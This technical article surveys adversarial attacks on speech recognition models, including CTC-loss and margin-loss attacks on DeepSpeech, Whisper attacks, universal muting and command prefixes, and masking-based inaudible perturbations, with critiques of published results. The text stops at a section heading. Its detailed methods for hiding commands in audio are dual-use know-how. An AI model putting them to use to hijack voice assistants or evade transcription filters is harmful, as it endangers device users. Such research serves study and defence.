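# Adversarial attacks on speech and audio systems

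## Speech models and adversarial examples

An adversarial attack on a speech or audio system is a small, calculated change to a sound that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output. A listener still hears the original sentence, perhaps with a faint hiss, but the model outputs a different sentence, emotion or speaker's name. A wrong output can have real effects because phones and home assistants carry out spoken commands, and some locks check identity by voice.

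The attacker adds a signal δ, called the *perturbation*, to a recording x to produce the *adversarial example* x + δ. Researchers first studied adversarial examples in image recognition, where δ changes the values of pixels. Attacks on audio are more complicated because a speech recogniser outputs a whole sentence rather than one label, and because most audio models discard part of the sound before it reaches the neural network.

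### From sound wave to numbers

A microphone turns air pressure into an electrical signal, and a converter measures that signal at fixed intervals. Speech models usually work with 16,000 of these measurements, or samples, per second. A recording can only hold frequencies below half its sampling rate, according to Hugging Face's course page *Introduction to audio data*. At 16,000 samples per second, it can capture frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, which is enough for speech. Each sample is typically a 16-bit integer from −32,768 to 32,767. Five seconds of speech is therefore a list of 80,000 integers, and an attacker who has the file can change any of them. Changing samples by 1 is inaudible in practice because the rounding that produces 16-bit audio already adds noise of about that size to every recording.

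Many models take as input a *spectrogram* computed from this list rather than the list itself. A program first cuts the list into short overlapping windows, commonly 25 milliseconds (400 samples) long with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, then uses a Fourier transform to compute the strength of each frequency in each window. The spectrogram shows these strengths with time along one axis and frequency along the other. The transform also gives the phase of each frequency, meaning its position in its cycle, but speech software often discards this.

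The human ear separates low frequencies more finely than high ones, and the mel scale imitates this. A bank of filters, often 40 or 80, sums the energy in bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, and the model receives the logarithm of each sum. Older systems also apply a discrete cosine transform, which compresses the band values into a short list of *mel-frequency cepstral coefficients* (MFCCs).

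Feature extraction compresses audio severely. In *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, Gong and Poellabauer (2018) report that a frame of 160 to 320 samples, at 8,000 samples a second, is reduced to 13 to 39 numbers. This discards phase and the fine detail within each frequency band. Two sounds that differ plainly to a listener can therefore produce almost the same features, which an attacker can exploit. The loss can also hinder an attacker who alters the features, because the waveform must then be rebuilt from them, and Gong and Poellabauer point out that rebuilding can distort the sound more than the perturbation does. An attacker can avoid this by treating the step from samples to features as a differentiable function and computing the perturbation on the samples themselves.

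### One recording, three models

DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), splits audio into 50 frames per second, so a five-second recording becomes 250 frames. For each frame, the network outputs 28 probabilities: one for each letter, one for the space and one for a blank symbol that means "no new character here". A fixed rule then turns the frames into text by merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks. For example, with a dash for the blank, the six frames a a b – – b become "abb".

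Many frame sequences collapse into the same text, and the probability of a text is the sum over all of them. Suppose a clip has only two frames, and in each one the network gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. Three sequences produce the text "a": a a (0.16), a – (0.24) and – a (0.24), together 0.64. The negative logarithm of that sum, about 0.45, is the *CTC loss* (connectionist temporal classification). An attacker can lower this loss for a false text, just as training lowers it for the correct one. The most likely single sequence is two blanks, at 0.36, so a greedy decoder, which takes the top symbol in every frame, would output nothing. A beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and adds up their sequences, would find "a", so an attacker has to account for the decoder as well as the network.

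wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, two models that researchers pretrain on large amounts of speech and then adapt to many tasks, end in the same way once someone adapts them for recognition. They begin differently. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, HuBERT takes in the raw samples, and seven layers of learned filters replace the spectrogram and shorten the sequence 320 times. The 80,000 samples become 250 frames.

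OpenAI's Whisper is an encoder-decoder. It uses 128 mel bands and a new frame every 10 milliseconds, so five seconds of speech fill 500 frames, and its first layers halve that to 250 vectors. After the encoder has processed them, a decoder generates the text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of each token depends on the audio X and on every token before it:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = p(y₁ | X) · p(y₂ | y₁, X) · … · p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

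When a speech model generates text one token at a time, the attacker's loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the tokens in the desired text. The model does not spell out the text frame by frame, so the attacker cannot steer the output that way. Changing an early token also changes the probabilities of all later tokens.

A classifier for paralinguistics (how something is said and by whom) maps all 80,000 samples to a single label, such as "angry" or "calm". In one design that Gong and Poellabauer describe, the first layers process the recording in 125 pieces of 40 milliseconds each, and later layers merge the results into one decision. The attacker only needs to change that decision, and doesn't have to make the model transcribe a particular sentence.

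### The adversarial example as an optimisation problem

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes how the loss changes with each sample of the input. This list of slopes, the gradient, turns the search for an adversarial example into an optimisation problem. Gong and Poellabauer state the plain version, here with δ for the perturbation:

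minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here f is the model, x is the original audio, and δ is the perturbation. Its size, ‖δ‖, can be measured by the largest change to any sample. An attack that forces a particular output t must satisfy f(x + δ) = t. Carlini and Wagner also require x + δ to stay within the 16-bit range, because an audio file could not store it otherwise.

Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, turn the problem round. They fix a limit ε on the size and look for the most damage within it:

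maximise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where y is the correct output and ℓ the loss. The first form shows how quiet an attack can be, the second how much harm a given loudness can do. A result in one form does not convert into a result in the other, which makes many published figures hard to compare.

Neither problem can be solved exactly for deep networks. Transcriptions also change in discrete steps, from one string of letters to another, so they give no gradient to follow. Attackers therefore replace the condition on the transcription with a smooth loss ℓ and minimise the weighted sum ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t). A larger c puts more weight on reaching the target and less on keeping the perturbation quiet.

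The approximation that takes the least computation is the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), δ = ε · sign(∇ₓℓ), which moves every sample up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. The step can be tiny because the effects add up. In a purely linear model with weights of equal size, 80,000 changes that all move the output in the same direction shift it about 283 times (√80,000) as far as random noise of the same strength typically does, because most of the noise's effects cancel out. Real speech models are far from linear, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time.

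### What the attacker wants and knows

An *untargeted* attack causes any error, while a *targeted* attack forces an output that the attacker chose. The two differ greatly for a speech recogniser. Carlini and Wagner give the example of an untargeted attack that changes "test sentence" to "test sentense", which formally succeeds but has no practical use. For a classifier with two labels, the two kinds of attack are the same, because the only possible error is the one the attacker wants.

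In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters, but may be able to send in sounds and read the results. Otherwise, the attacker may have to compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it *transfers*, meaning that it also works on the target model.

A *digital* attack feeds the altered file straight to the model. An *over-the-air* attack must still work after the audio passes through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, each of which changes the signal more than many perturbations do. These divisions are still in use. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and other physical systems, sorts attacks on machine vision into white-box and black-box, digital and physical.

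Most attacks compute δ for one recording, which the attacker must have in advance. Live speech isn't available in advance, so disrupting it requires a *universal perturbation*, a single δ that works on many recordings. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner listed the existence of such perturbations in audio as an open question, which *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) addressed.

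A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the attack's settings. A white-box, digital attack optimized separately for each recording may succeed every time, but that is almost no evidence that it would work when played across a room to a stranger's phone.

### Measuring an attack

*Decibels* (dB) express a ratio on a logarithmic scale. For amplitudes, the formula is 20 · log₁₀ of the ratio, so 6 dB is roughly a factor of two and 20 dB is a factor of ten. Carlini and Wagner compare the largest sample of the perturbation with the largest sample of the recording, so a more negative value means the perturbation is quieter relative to the recording. If the recording peaks at 10,000 and the perturbation at 100, the perturbation lies at 20 · log₁₀(100 / 10,000) = −40 dB.

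The *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) measures the strength of the recording relative to the perturbation, so a higher number means a quieter perturbation. It usually compares average strength rather than peaks. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) played spoken commands at 88 dB in a room with 73 dB of background noise. The SNR was 88 − 73 = 15 dB, which means the command had about 5.6 times the amplitude of the noise. For an adversarial example, the perturbation takes the place of the room noise in this calculation.

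Two perturbations with the same peak measure can have very different SNRs. Suppose the recording has a peak amplitude of 10,000 and a root-mean-square amplitude of 1,000. A perturbation that shifts every sample by 100 has an SNR of 20 dB, while a click that shifts just one of the 80,000 samples by 100 has an SNR of 69 dB. Both are −40 dB by the peak measure. Neither measure reflects pitch or whether a louder sound masks the perturbation.

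For recognisers the usual measure of damage is the *word error rate* (WER). Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), in the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, give the formula:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate (WER) is (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the correct text. Cisse and colleagues give the example of a 25-word sentence about a woman who leads her son by the hand behind two maids with candlesticks. Google Voice, a transcription service, made five substitutions in the original clip, including "let" for "led" and "walks" for "walked", so the WER was 5 / 25 = 20%. For the adversarial version, it returned 21 words, beginning "Mary was grateful then admitted". This transcript differs from the correct text by at least 16 substitutions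 and 4 deletions, so the WER was 20 / 25 = 80%.

Jurafsky and Martin report word error rates (WER) from about 2023–24 of 1.4% on clean audiobook speech and 25.5% on dinner-party conversation. WER can exceed 100%. If the speaker says "stop" and the recogniser outputs "please do not stop", the three insertions over one spoken word give a WER of 300%. WER also weights all words equally, so dropping the "not" from a ten-word instruction gives a WER of only 10% even though it reverses the meaning.

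The *success rate* is the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted. Carlini and colleagues played one hidden command 100 times through a loudspeaker, and the recogniser transcribed it correctly 82 times. Because all 100 plays used the same file, this 82% success rate measures how reliably that file works, not how often the method produces a working file. Studies also differ in what they count as success. Carlini and Wagner counted a transcription only if it matched the target exactly.

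### The first attacks, 2015 to 2018

The earliest attacks on speech recognisers used distorted spoken commands rather than commands hidden in a normal recording. In *Cocaine Noodles* (a phrase that Google's assistant often mistook for "OK Google"), Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reduced spoken commands to mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a small set of numbers describing the sound, and rebuilt audio from them. They adjusted the settings by hand until Google's recogniser still accepted the result but people struggled to understand it. A phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeakers carried out every command they selected. At least half of the listeners who transcribed the distorted "OK Google" made as many errors as the phrase has speech sounds, or more.

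Carlini and colleagues repeated this black-box attack a year later with background noise in the room. Phones recognized 60% of the mangled commands and 85% of the normal ones, while people understood 41% and 81%, respectively. Listeners understood the mangled "call 911" 94% of the time, more often than the normal version. The disguise failed because the researchers, who already knew the phrase, had misjudged how clear it was.

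Their white-box attack, on the open-source recogniser CMU Sphinx, was much harder for people to understand. It built the sound from scratch, using about four frames for each speech sound where a human speaker might use a dozen, and it played and re-recorded the audio during the computation to correct for the loudspeaker. One command took 32 hours to generate. Only one of 377 human transcriptions of these commands had the right meaning.

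Gong and Poellabauer do not count sounds that resemble no legitimate speech as adversarial examples in the strict sense, because there is no original input to compare them with. A person nearby would hear a strange noise and might well wonder about it.

Cisse and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research and Bar-Ilan University, started from real speech in 2017 and aimed at the word error rate itself. WER moves in whole words and has no gradient, so their loss, Houdini, multiplies it by a smooth factor:

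P(g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ) · ℓ(ŷ, y), with γ drawn from a standard normal distribution

Here g is the model's score for a text, y the correct text, ŷ the competing one, and ℓ the WER between them. The probability rises towards 1 as the score for ŷ increases relative to the score for y, and its derivative is a short formula. On 2,620 clips of audiobook speech, with a small perturbation (ε = 0.05), Houdini caused a WER 2.3 times as high as an attack through the CTC loss did.

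About 100 people then took a listening test. They heard an original clip and an altered one, then a third, and had to say which of the two the third matched. They were right 53.73% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and Cisse and colleagues concluded that the difference was not significant. That conclusion is doubtful, because at least nine people judged each of 100 clips. If those 900 or more judgements were independent, guessing would score between about 46.7% and 53.3% in 95% of such tests, so listeners could probably hear a very faint difference.

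The evidence for transfer to Google Voice comes from playing such clips to an Android phone. It consists of a few printed transcripts with no overall error rate, so it shows that transfer can happen but not how often.

Houdini could push a transcription only towards text that sounded similar to the original. When the target for a clip about Saint Francis Xavier was "a green thank saint frenzier", the model output "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". The following year, Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech transcribe any recording as any phrase they chose. In August 2018, Yuan, Chen and colleagues presented *CommanderSong*, an attack meant for practical use against voice recognition.

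## Forcing a chosen transcription

Carlini and Wagner published their attack on DeepSpeech in January 2018. On their demonstration page, a speaker reads "without the dataset the article is useless". DeepSpeech transcribes an altered version of the recording as "okay google browse to evil dot com", although the two sound nearly the same.

### Alignments and the CTC loss

An *alignment* of a phrase is any sequence of symbols, one per frame, that the decoder reduces to that phrase. For example, it reduces "a a b – – b" to "abb", where "–" is a blank. Without a blank between them, the two b's would merge and the text would be "ab". A target phrase therefore fits a clip only if the clip has a frame for every character and an extra frame for every doubled letter.

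CTC treats the outputs of different frames as independent once the audio is given. The probability of an alignment π is then the product of the probabilities of its symbols, and the probability of a phrase p is the sum over all its alignments:

Pr(p | x) = Σ_π Π_i f(x)ᵢ[πᵢ]

CTC loss = −log Pr(p | x)

Here f(x)ᵢ[k] is the probability that the network gives to symbol k in frame i.

The sum has far too many terms to write out. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) gives the number of alignments between T frames and U characters with no doubled letters as the binomial coefficient "T + U choose T − U". For two frames and one character this is 3, as in the previous section's example. For 100 frames and 50 characters it is about 2 × 10⁴⁰.

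Dynamic programming avoids the listing by merging alignments that have reached the same point. Write the phrase with a blank before, between and after its characters, so that "a" becomes Z = (–, a, –). Let α(s, t) be the total probability of all partial alignments that are at entry s of Z in frame t. Then:

α(s, t) = [α(s, t−1) + α(s−1, t−1) + α(s−2, t−1)] · f(x)ₜ[z_s]

The three terms stand for staying on the same entry, moving on by one, and skipping a blank. The last term applies only if entry s is a character that differs from the character before it. Otherwise, the skip would drop a character or merge a doubled one.

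In the two-frame example, "a" has a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6 in each frame. After the first frame, the totals for the three entries are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. After the second, they are:

- first blank: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- "a": (0.4 + 0.6) × 0.4 = 0.40
- last blank: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

A finished alignment ends on the last character or on the blank after it, so the probability of "a" is 0.40 + 0.24 = 0.64, the same as before. The method needs about 10,000 totals for 100 frames and 50 characters. Each total is computed by addition and multiplication, so the loss has a gradient that an attacker can follow.

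### Lowering the cap

Carlini and Wagner use the CTC loss as a smooth substitute for the condition that the decoder outputs the target t. A CTC loss of zero guarantees success because the target then has a probability of 1, but the decoder often outputs the target long before the loss reaches zero. In one example they plotted, it did so once the loss fell below 10, when the target's probability was only about 1 in 22,000. Perturbations that minimise the CTC loss can therefore be louder than necessary.

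A second problem is that the peak level, which Carlini and Wagner write as dBₓ(δ), depends on a single sample. If gradient descent pushes that sample down, another becomes the largest, and the search tends to oscillate without settling. They therefore penalise the sum of squares of all samples and turn the peak into a cap, τ:

minimise |δ|² + c · CTC loss(x + δ, t) subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

The search starts with a loose cap, τ, on the perturbation. Each time it finds a perturbation that works, the attacker lowers τ and continues from that perturbation, until the search finds no further solution. The result is the last perturbation that worked.

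The code that Carlini and Wagner released, a later version than the one behind their published results, starts by capping the perturbation's peak at 2,000 on the 16-bit scale. It checks the transcription every ten steps and multiplies the cap by 0.8 after each success, a reduction of about 2 dB. If the perturbation is already quieter than the cap, the program first lowers the cap to the perturbation's peak. Nine successes bring the cap down to 268 or less. A factor closer to 1 would give a quieter result but take longer.

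The gradient must pass back through the feature extraction at every step, so the released code reimplements DeepSpeech's MFCC computation with differentiable operations. It strengthens high frequencies by subtracting 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample, takes 512-sample windows that start every 320 samples, and keeps 26 coefficients per window.

A single audio sample falls into one or two windows. DeepSpeech processes each window together with the nine on either side, so changing one sample alters the network's input at 19 or 20 successive steps. The network is also recurrent, passing information from one frame to the next, so the effect can spread further. It therefore makes sense to adjust the whole recording at once, whereas the earlier hidden voice commands came from a frame-by-frame search.

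Carlini and Wagner ran Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step size for each variable, for up to 5,000 steps. They also tried the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. Moving in the direction of that step at first lowered the loss faster than moving towards a known adversarial example, but the loss soon levelled off, far above the level at which the target transcription appears. They attributed this to the non-linearity of the features and of the recurrent network. A single step could still cause untargeted errors.

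### Results on 1,000 pairs

Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on the first 100 test clips of Mozilla's Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. For each clip, they randomly chose ten incorrect target phrases from those that could fit, and all 1,000 attacks succeeded.

The perturbations had a mean level of −31 dB. If a recording peaks at 10,000, a perturbation at that level peaks at 10,000 × 10^(−31/20), or about 282. The 95% interval ran from −15 dB to −45 dB, or peaks from 1,778 down to 56 for the same recording.

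Carlini and Wagner compare the mean distortion of −31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. They also describe the altered audio as "over 99.9% similar" to the original. They don't define this percentage, but it fits the mean if it refers to energy, because the perturbation's peak amplitude is 2.8% of the recording's and 0.0282² is about 0.0008. The amplitude figure is more relevant to whether a listener can hear the perturbation.

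Each extra character in the target raised the perturbation by about 0.1 dB, but longer recordings were easier to attack. The two effects seemed to roughly cancel out, though Carlini and Wagner could not confirm this statistically.

Generating one adversarial example took about an hour on a single Nvidia 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card. Generating ten at once cut this to a few minutes each, plus some individual fine-tuning afterwards. That is much faster than the 32 hours needed for one hidden command in 2016, but far too slow for live speech.

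### A loss that leaves correct characters alone

Minimizing the CTC loss produces changes that the attacker doesn't need. Suppose the target is "ABCD" and the model already outputs "ABCX". Only the last character has to change, but making the model more confident in the "A" also lowers the loss. The search therefore uses part of the perturbation on characters that are already right.

Carlini and Wagner therefore replace it with a *margin loss*, which for one frame is:

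ℓ(y, t) = max(m − y[t], 0)

Here y[t] is the score of the target symbol and m is the highest score of any other symbol. If "X" scores 0.6 and "D" 0.3, the loss is 0.3. As soon as "D" overtakes "X", the loss is zero, and the search has no reason to change that frame any further. (Their paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, in the Carlini and Wagner workshop version too. That would penalise a frame for being right, so it must be a slip.)

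The margin loss needs to know which symbol belongs in which frame, whereas the CTC loss covers all alignments together. Trying every alignment is impossible, so the attack has two stages. The first finds an adversarial example with the CTC loss, as before, and reads off the most likely symbol in each frame. The second stage keeps this alignment π fixed and starts from the perturbation that the first stage found:

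minimise |δ|² + Σ_i cᵢ · ℓ(f(x + δ)ᵢ, πᵢ) subject to dBₓ(δ) < τ

Each position now has its own weight cᵢ in place of the single constant c. Some characters are harder to force than others, and a shared constant large enough for the hardest would give the other positions more weight than necessary.

The perturbation's mean level relative to the recording fell from −31 dB to −38 dB. For a recording that peaks at 10,000, this lowers the perturbation's peak from 282 to 126. Carlini and Wagner changed the loss, the alignment and the weights together, so their results don't show how much each change helped.

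The quieter attack is certain to work only against greedy decoding. Against beam search, the output was often closer to the target than to the original sentence, but it didn't match the target exactly. The two-frame example shows how this can happen. The blank is the most probable symbol in both frames, so the margin loss for a silent target is already zero, yet beam search outputs "a". The CTC loss accounts for these competing alignments because it uses the total probability of the target.

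### Dense text, music and silence

DeepSpeech can output at most one character per frame, or 50 characters per second. Carlini and Wagner could force text at this maximum rate, about three times as fast as ordinary English speech. At that rate, each frame has to hold exactly one character, so there is only one possible alignment and the attack can use the margin loss from the start. Forcing text this fast required a much louder perturbation, at −18 dB on average.

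The original recording does not have to contain speech. When the attack ran for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000 on five-second clips of classical music, the mean level of the perturbation was −20 dB. In one published example, DeepSpeech transcribes an altered four-second clip from a Bach cello suite as "speech can be embedded in music".

An attacker can also hide speech by making the recogniser output nothing. Targeting an empty phrase works, but Carlini and Wagner got slightly better results by counting any mixture of blanks and spaces as silence. Their loss for each frame is the amount by which the highest letter score exceeds the higher of the blank and space scores, or zero if it doesn't. They could turn any phrase into silence with perturbations below −45 dB.

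| Attack on DeepSpeech | Mean level | Peak of the perturbation if the recording peaks at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to another phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 282 |
| Speech to another phrase, margin loss (greedy decoding only) | −38 dB | 126 |
| 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 1,259 |
| Music to a phrase | −20 dB | 1,000 |
| Speech to silence | below −45 dB (not a mean) | below 56 |

Longer recordings are easier to attack, perhaps because silence is so easy to produce. A long recording contains many sounds, so the attacker can suppress the ones that don't fit and keep a sequence close to the target. In a short recording, the attacker has to create sounds that were never there.

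### What the attack needs

The 100% success rate depends on full access to the model. Carlini and Wagner had DeepSpeech's parameters and could reproduce its feature extraction exactly. They expected others to extend the attack to models whose parameters are secret, but did not try this.

They fed each altered file directly to the recogniser. Their examples stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone, and they acknowledged that this limited the real-world threat. Researchers are still studying how to make attacks survive playback. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026), researchers played each attack ten times from a portable speaker to a laptop to measure how often it still worked.

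The quietest perturbations were also fragile. Random noise too weak to disturb the transcription of normal speech could remove the false text. By optimising over many noisy versions, Carlini and Wagner made an example that withstood noise at −30 dB, but its perturbation was about 10 dB louder, roughly three times the amplitude. MP3 compression can also break the attack, which users can try in the interactive tool ADAGIO.

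Carlini and Wagner invited readers to judge the clips for themselves rather than running a listening test. They wrote on their demonstration page that the difference is "subtle" but audible to someone who listens closely. Later listening tests found that many people notice it.

### The same attack on newer recognisers

Mozilla has discontinued *Project DeepSpeech*, and its code has been read-only since June 2025. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) sorts current recognisers into three families: CTC models, encoder-decoders such as Whisper, and systems that pass encoded speech to a large language model.

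CTC is no longer the most accurate choice, but it is fast. In the *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), the lowest word error rates came from models that combine a Conformer encoder, which mixes convolution with attention, and a transformer decoder. The best CTC model ranked 34th. Developers still build new CTC models. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) describes one with 470 million parameters, small enough to avoid the computation a language model requires. The original loss therefore still applies to some current systems. For the others, the attacker uses the sum of token losses from the previous section.

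The newer designs did not generally make the attack harder. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, ran it on seven recognisers with 100 audiobook clips. On two models built from LSTMs, the type of recurrent network in DeepSpeech, it succeeded on 66% and 91% of clips, with signal-to-noise ratios of 14 and 23 dB. On two transformers and three versions of wav2vec 2.0, it succeeded every time, and the perturbations were quieter (32 to 40 dB). These ratios compare average strength, so they can't be compared with the −31 dB for DeepSpeech. The ranking also depends on the attack, as the transformers were more robust than the LSTMs against an untargeted gradient attack.

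Whisper needed a change to the loss. In Olivier and Raj (2022), *There is more than one kind of robustness*, the standard attack had trouble because the first token of the transcript was especially hard to force. Giving that token double weight worked well:

loss = [2ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_L] / (L + 1)

where ℓᵢ is the loss for token i of the L tokens in the target. A likely reason is that Whisper predicts each token partly from the ones before it. Once the transcript begins with "OK Google", the decoder itself makes a command more plausible, but the first word has no such help.

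The modified attack made Whisper output "OK Google, browse to evil.com" for 76% to 100% of clips with the English-only models and 53% to 82% with the multilingual ones. Attacking the medium-sized model took about 25 minutes per clip on an A100 data-centre GPU. The differences between models are weak evidence, because Olivier and Raj used only 17 clips, so each clip changes the success rate by almost six percentage points. They say they counted only attacks with a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 dB, but they report averages of 29.5 and 26.6 dB for the two largest multilingual models, so some of the counted attacks must have been louder than that limit allows.

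Attacks succeeded almost every time in a larger test. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) attacked twelve English recognisers: three versions each of a wav2vec 2.0 model with CTC, a recurrent encoder-decoder, a transformer and Whisper. They used 100 clips per model, each with a different target, and ran the attack for 4,000 steps, twice as many as Olivier and Raj. For ten models, all 100 transcriptions matched the target. For the other two, a recurrent encoder-decoder and a version of Whisper, 99 and 92 matched. Pizarro and colleagues had trained their Whisper models further on audiobook speech, so the longer search may not be the only reason for the higher success rate.

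The same experiment showed that an adversarial example can depend closely on the number format a model uses for its calculations. Each model had three versions, one using a 32-bit format and two using different 16-bit formats. When Pizarro and colleagues ran the 32-bit Whisper model in one of the 16-bit formats, 72 of the 100 attacks no longer produced the exact target, although the model's accuracy on normal speech hardly changed.

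Exact matching overstates the strength of this defence. For the 32-bit CTC model, 83 of 100 transcriptions no longer matched the target after a switch to the other 16-bit format, but their word error rate against it was only 26%, so most of the attacker's words remained. An attacker who knows about the defence can also optimise over all three formats at once. When Pizarro and colleagues did this with German CTC models, every attack succeeded again, and the perturbations were only slightly louder.

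### One sound for any speech

Carlini and Wagner's attack needs a new computation for every recording. Whisper can be silenced with far less effort, because its decoder stops when it generates a special end-of-text token. The attacker only has to make it generate that token first, whereas silencing DeepSpeech requires keeping letters out of every frame, and a five-second clip has 250 frames.

In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed a 0.64-second sound that makes the end marker the most likely first token. They trained one sound for each of eight Whisper models on audiobook clips, then played it before clips not used in training. Between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts were empty. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The attack failed mostly on long clips. With the medium-sized model, the clips where it failed averaged 43 words, and those where it succeeded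 averaged 17. Even when the attack failed, the transcripts lost a large part of their words.

Listeners would probably hear the sound as a short burst of static. Raina and colleagues limited its amplitude to 2% of full scale, or about 655 on the 16-bit scale. That is well above the peak of 56 that silenced DeepSpeech in the example above. For smaller Whisper models, *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) reports settings that make the sound quieter while keeping most of its effect. Someone could use such a sound to get hate speech past an automatic filter, or to stop others from transcribing a private conversation.

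By October 2026, a single sound could also force a chosen transcript. Liu and colleagues train a prefix of about one second that makes the recogniser output the attacker's text whatever the speaker says next. They shape it to resemble an everyday noise, such as a notification tone, a car horn or ventilation, so listeners can hear it but have little reason to suspect it. Across 13 open models, the prefixes produced the chosen transcript in 93.4% of cases on average when the audio went straight to the model, and in 89.5% when a loudspeaker played it.

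## Making attacks inaudible and playable through the air

The prefixes that Liu and colleagues trained still work when played through a loudspeaker, but everyone in the room can hear them. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations are far quieter but stop working when played through a loudspeaker. Researchers have worked on both problems since 2018, and fixing one has usually made the other worse.

### The masking threshold

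A loud sound often keeps people from hearing a quieter one at a nearby frequency, even if the quieter one would be clear in silence. This is called *auditory masking*. MP3 encoders calculate this effect to decide which parts of a recording they can discard, and an attacker can use the same calculation to decide where to put a perturbation.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, compute a threshold for each window of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds. They measure the level of every frequency in the window, scale the levels so that the strongest is 96 dB, and look for *maskers*. A masker is a peak in the spectrum that is audible in silence and is the strongest sound within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the main hearing range into 24 bands that match the ear's resolution. Around 1,000 hertz,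 one Bark is roughly 160 hertz wide.

Each masker hides weaker sounds around it. For a masker with level P at position z on the Bark scale, the highest level it can hide at a distance of Δ Bark is:

T = P − 6.025 − 0.275z + S(Δ)

S(Δ) = 27Δ for lower frequencies (Δ ≤ 0)

S(Δ) = [−27 + 0.37 · max(P − 40, 0)] · Δ for higher frequencies

Loud sounds hide sounds above their own frequency much better than sounds below it. For example, an 80 dB tone at 1,000 hertz, where z is about 8.5, hides sounds of up to 72 dB at its own frequency. It hides sounds of up to 59 dB one Bark higher, near 1,165 hertz, but only up to 45 dB one Bark lower, near 850 hertz.

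The ear also has a threshold in silence, about 23 dB at 100 hertz, 3 dB at 1,000 hertz and −5 dB at 3,300 hertz. Qin and colleagues convert this threshold and all the values of T to powers, add them, and convert the sum back to decibels. A perturbation at frequency k has to stay below the resulting level, θₓ(k).

The 96 dB figure is a high guess at the playback volume. Masking spreads less towards higher frequencies when the sound is quieter, so the threshold may be too high for someone listening at a low volume.

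### Pushing the perturbation below it

Let p_δ(k) be the perturbation's level at frequency k on the same scale. Qin and colleagues penalise only the part above the threshold:

ℓ_θ(x, δ) = average over k of max(p_δ(k) − θₓ(k), 0)

This is a *hinge loss*. Where the threshold is 59 dB, a perturbation at 50 dB costs nothing and one at 65 dB costs 6. (The logarithms can make the gradients unstable, so the program compares powers instead of decibels, which makes large excesses count for much more.) The attacker then minimises:

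ℓ(x + δ, t) + α · ℓ_θ(x, δ)

where ℓ is the recogniser's loss for the target text t. Minimising this sum from the start worked badly, because a large perturbation is hard to force under the threshold while it is also trying out ways to fool the network. Qin and colleagues split the search in two. The first 1,000 steps ignore masking and shrink a cap on the perturbation's peak, much as Carlini and Wagner did. The next 4,000 steps drop the cap and use the full loss, so the perturbation may grow wherever the recording covers it.

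The weight α starts at 0.05. Every 20 steps, the program multiplies α by 1.2 if the attack currently works. Every 50 steps, it multiplies α by 0.8 if the attack currently fails.

The attacks targeted Lingvo, an encoder-decoder speech recogniser built largely from LSTMs. All 1,000 attacks on audiobook clips made Lingvo output the exact target sentence, whereas it transcribed only 58.6% of the original sentences without a mistake.

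### What listeners noticed

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online, asked them to wear headphones and let them replay the clips. In one test, people heard a single clip and said whether it had any background noise. They heard noise in 23% of the masked examples, 19% of the clean clips and 66% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack.

The difference between 19% and 23% isn't statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a modest real difference. If a third of the participants took it and each judged 20 clips, split evenly among the three kinds, the test would have missed a real difference of eight or nine percentage points about half the time.

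Direct comparison made the perturbation easier to detect. Given a clean clip and its masked version, listeners picked the clean one as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They picked the clean clip 82% of the time when the alternative was Carlini and Wagner's version. Other listeners judged whether two clips were identical. They said yes for 85% of the identical pairs, 76% of the clean and masked pairs, and 24% of the pairs with a Carlini-Wagner example.

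The single-clip test is closest to a real attack because a victim has no original to compare with. Still, "imperceptible" is too strong for a change that listeners can pick out two times in three.

### Scaling the gradient instead

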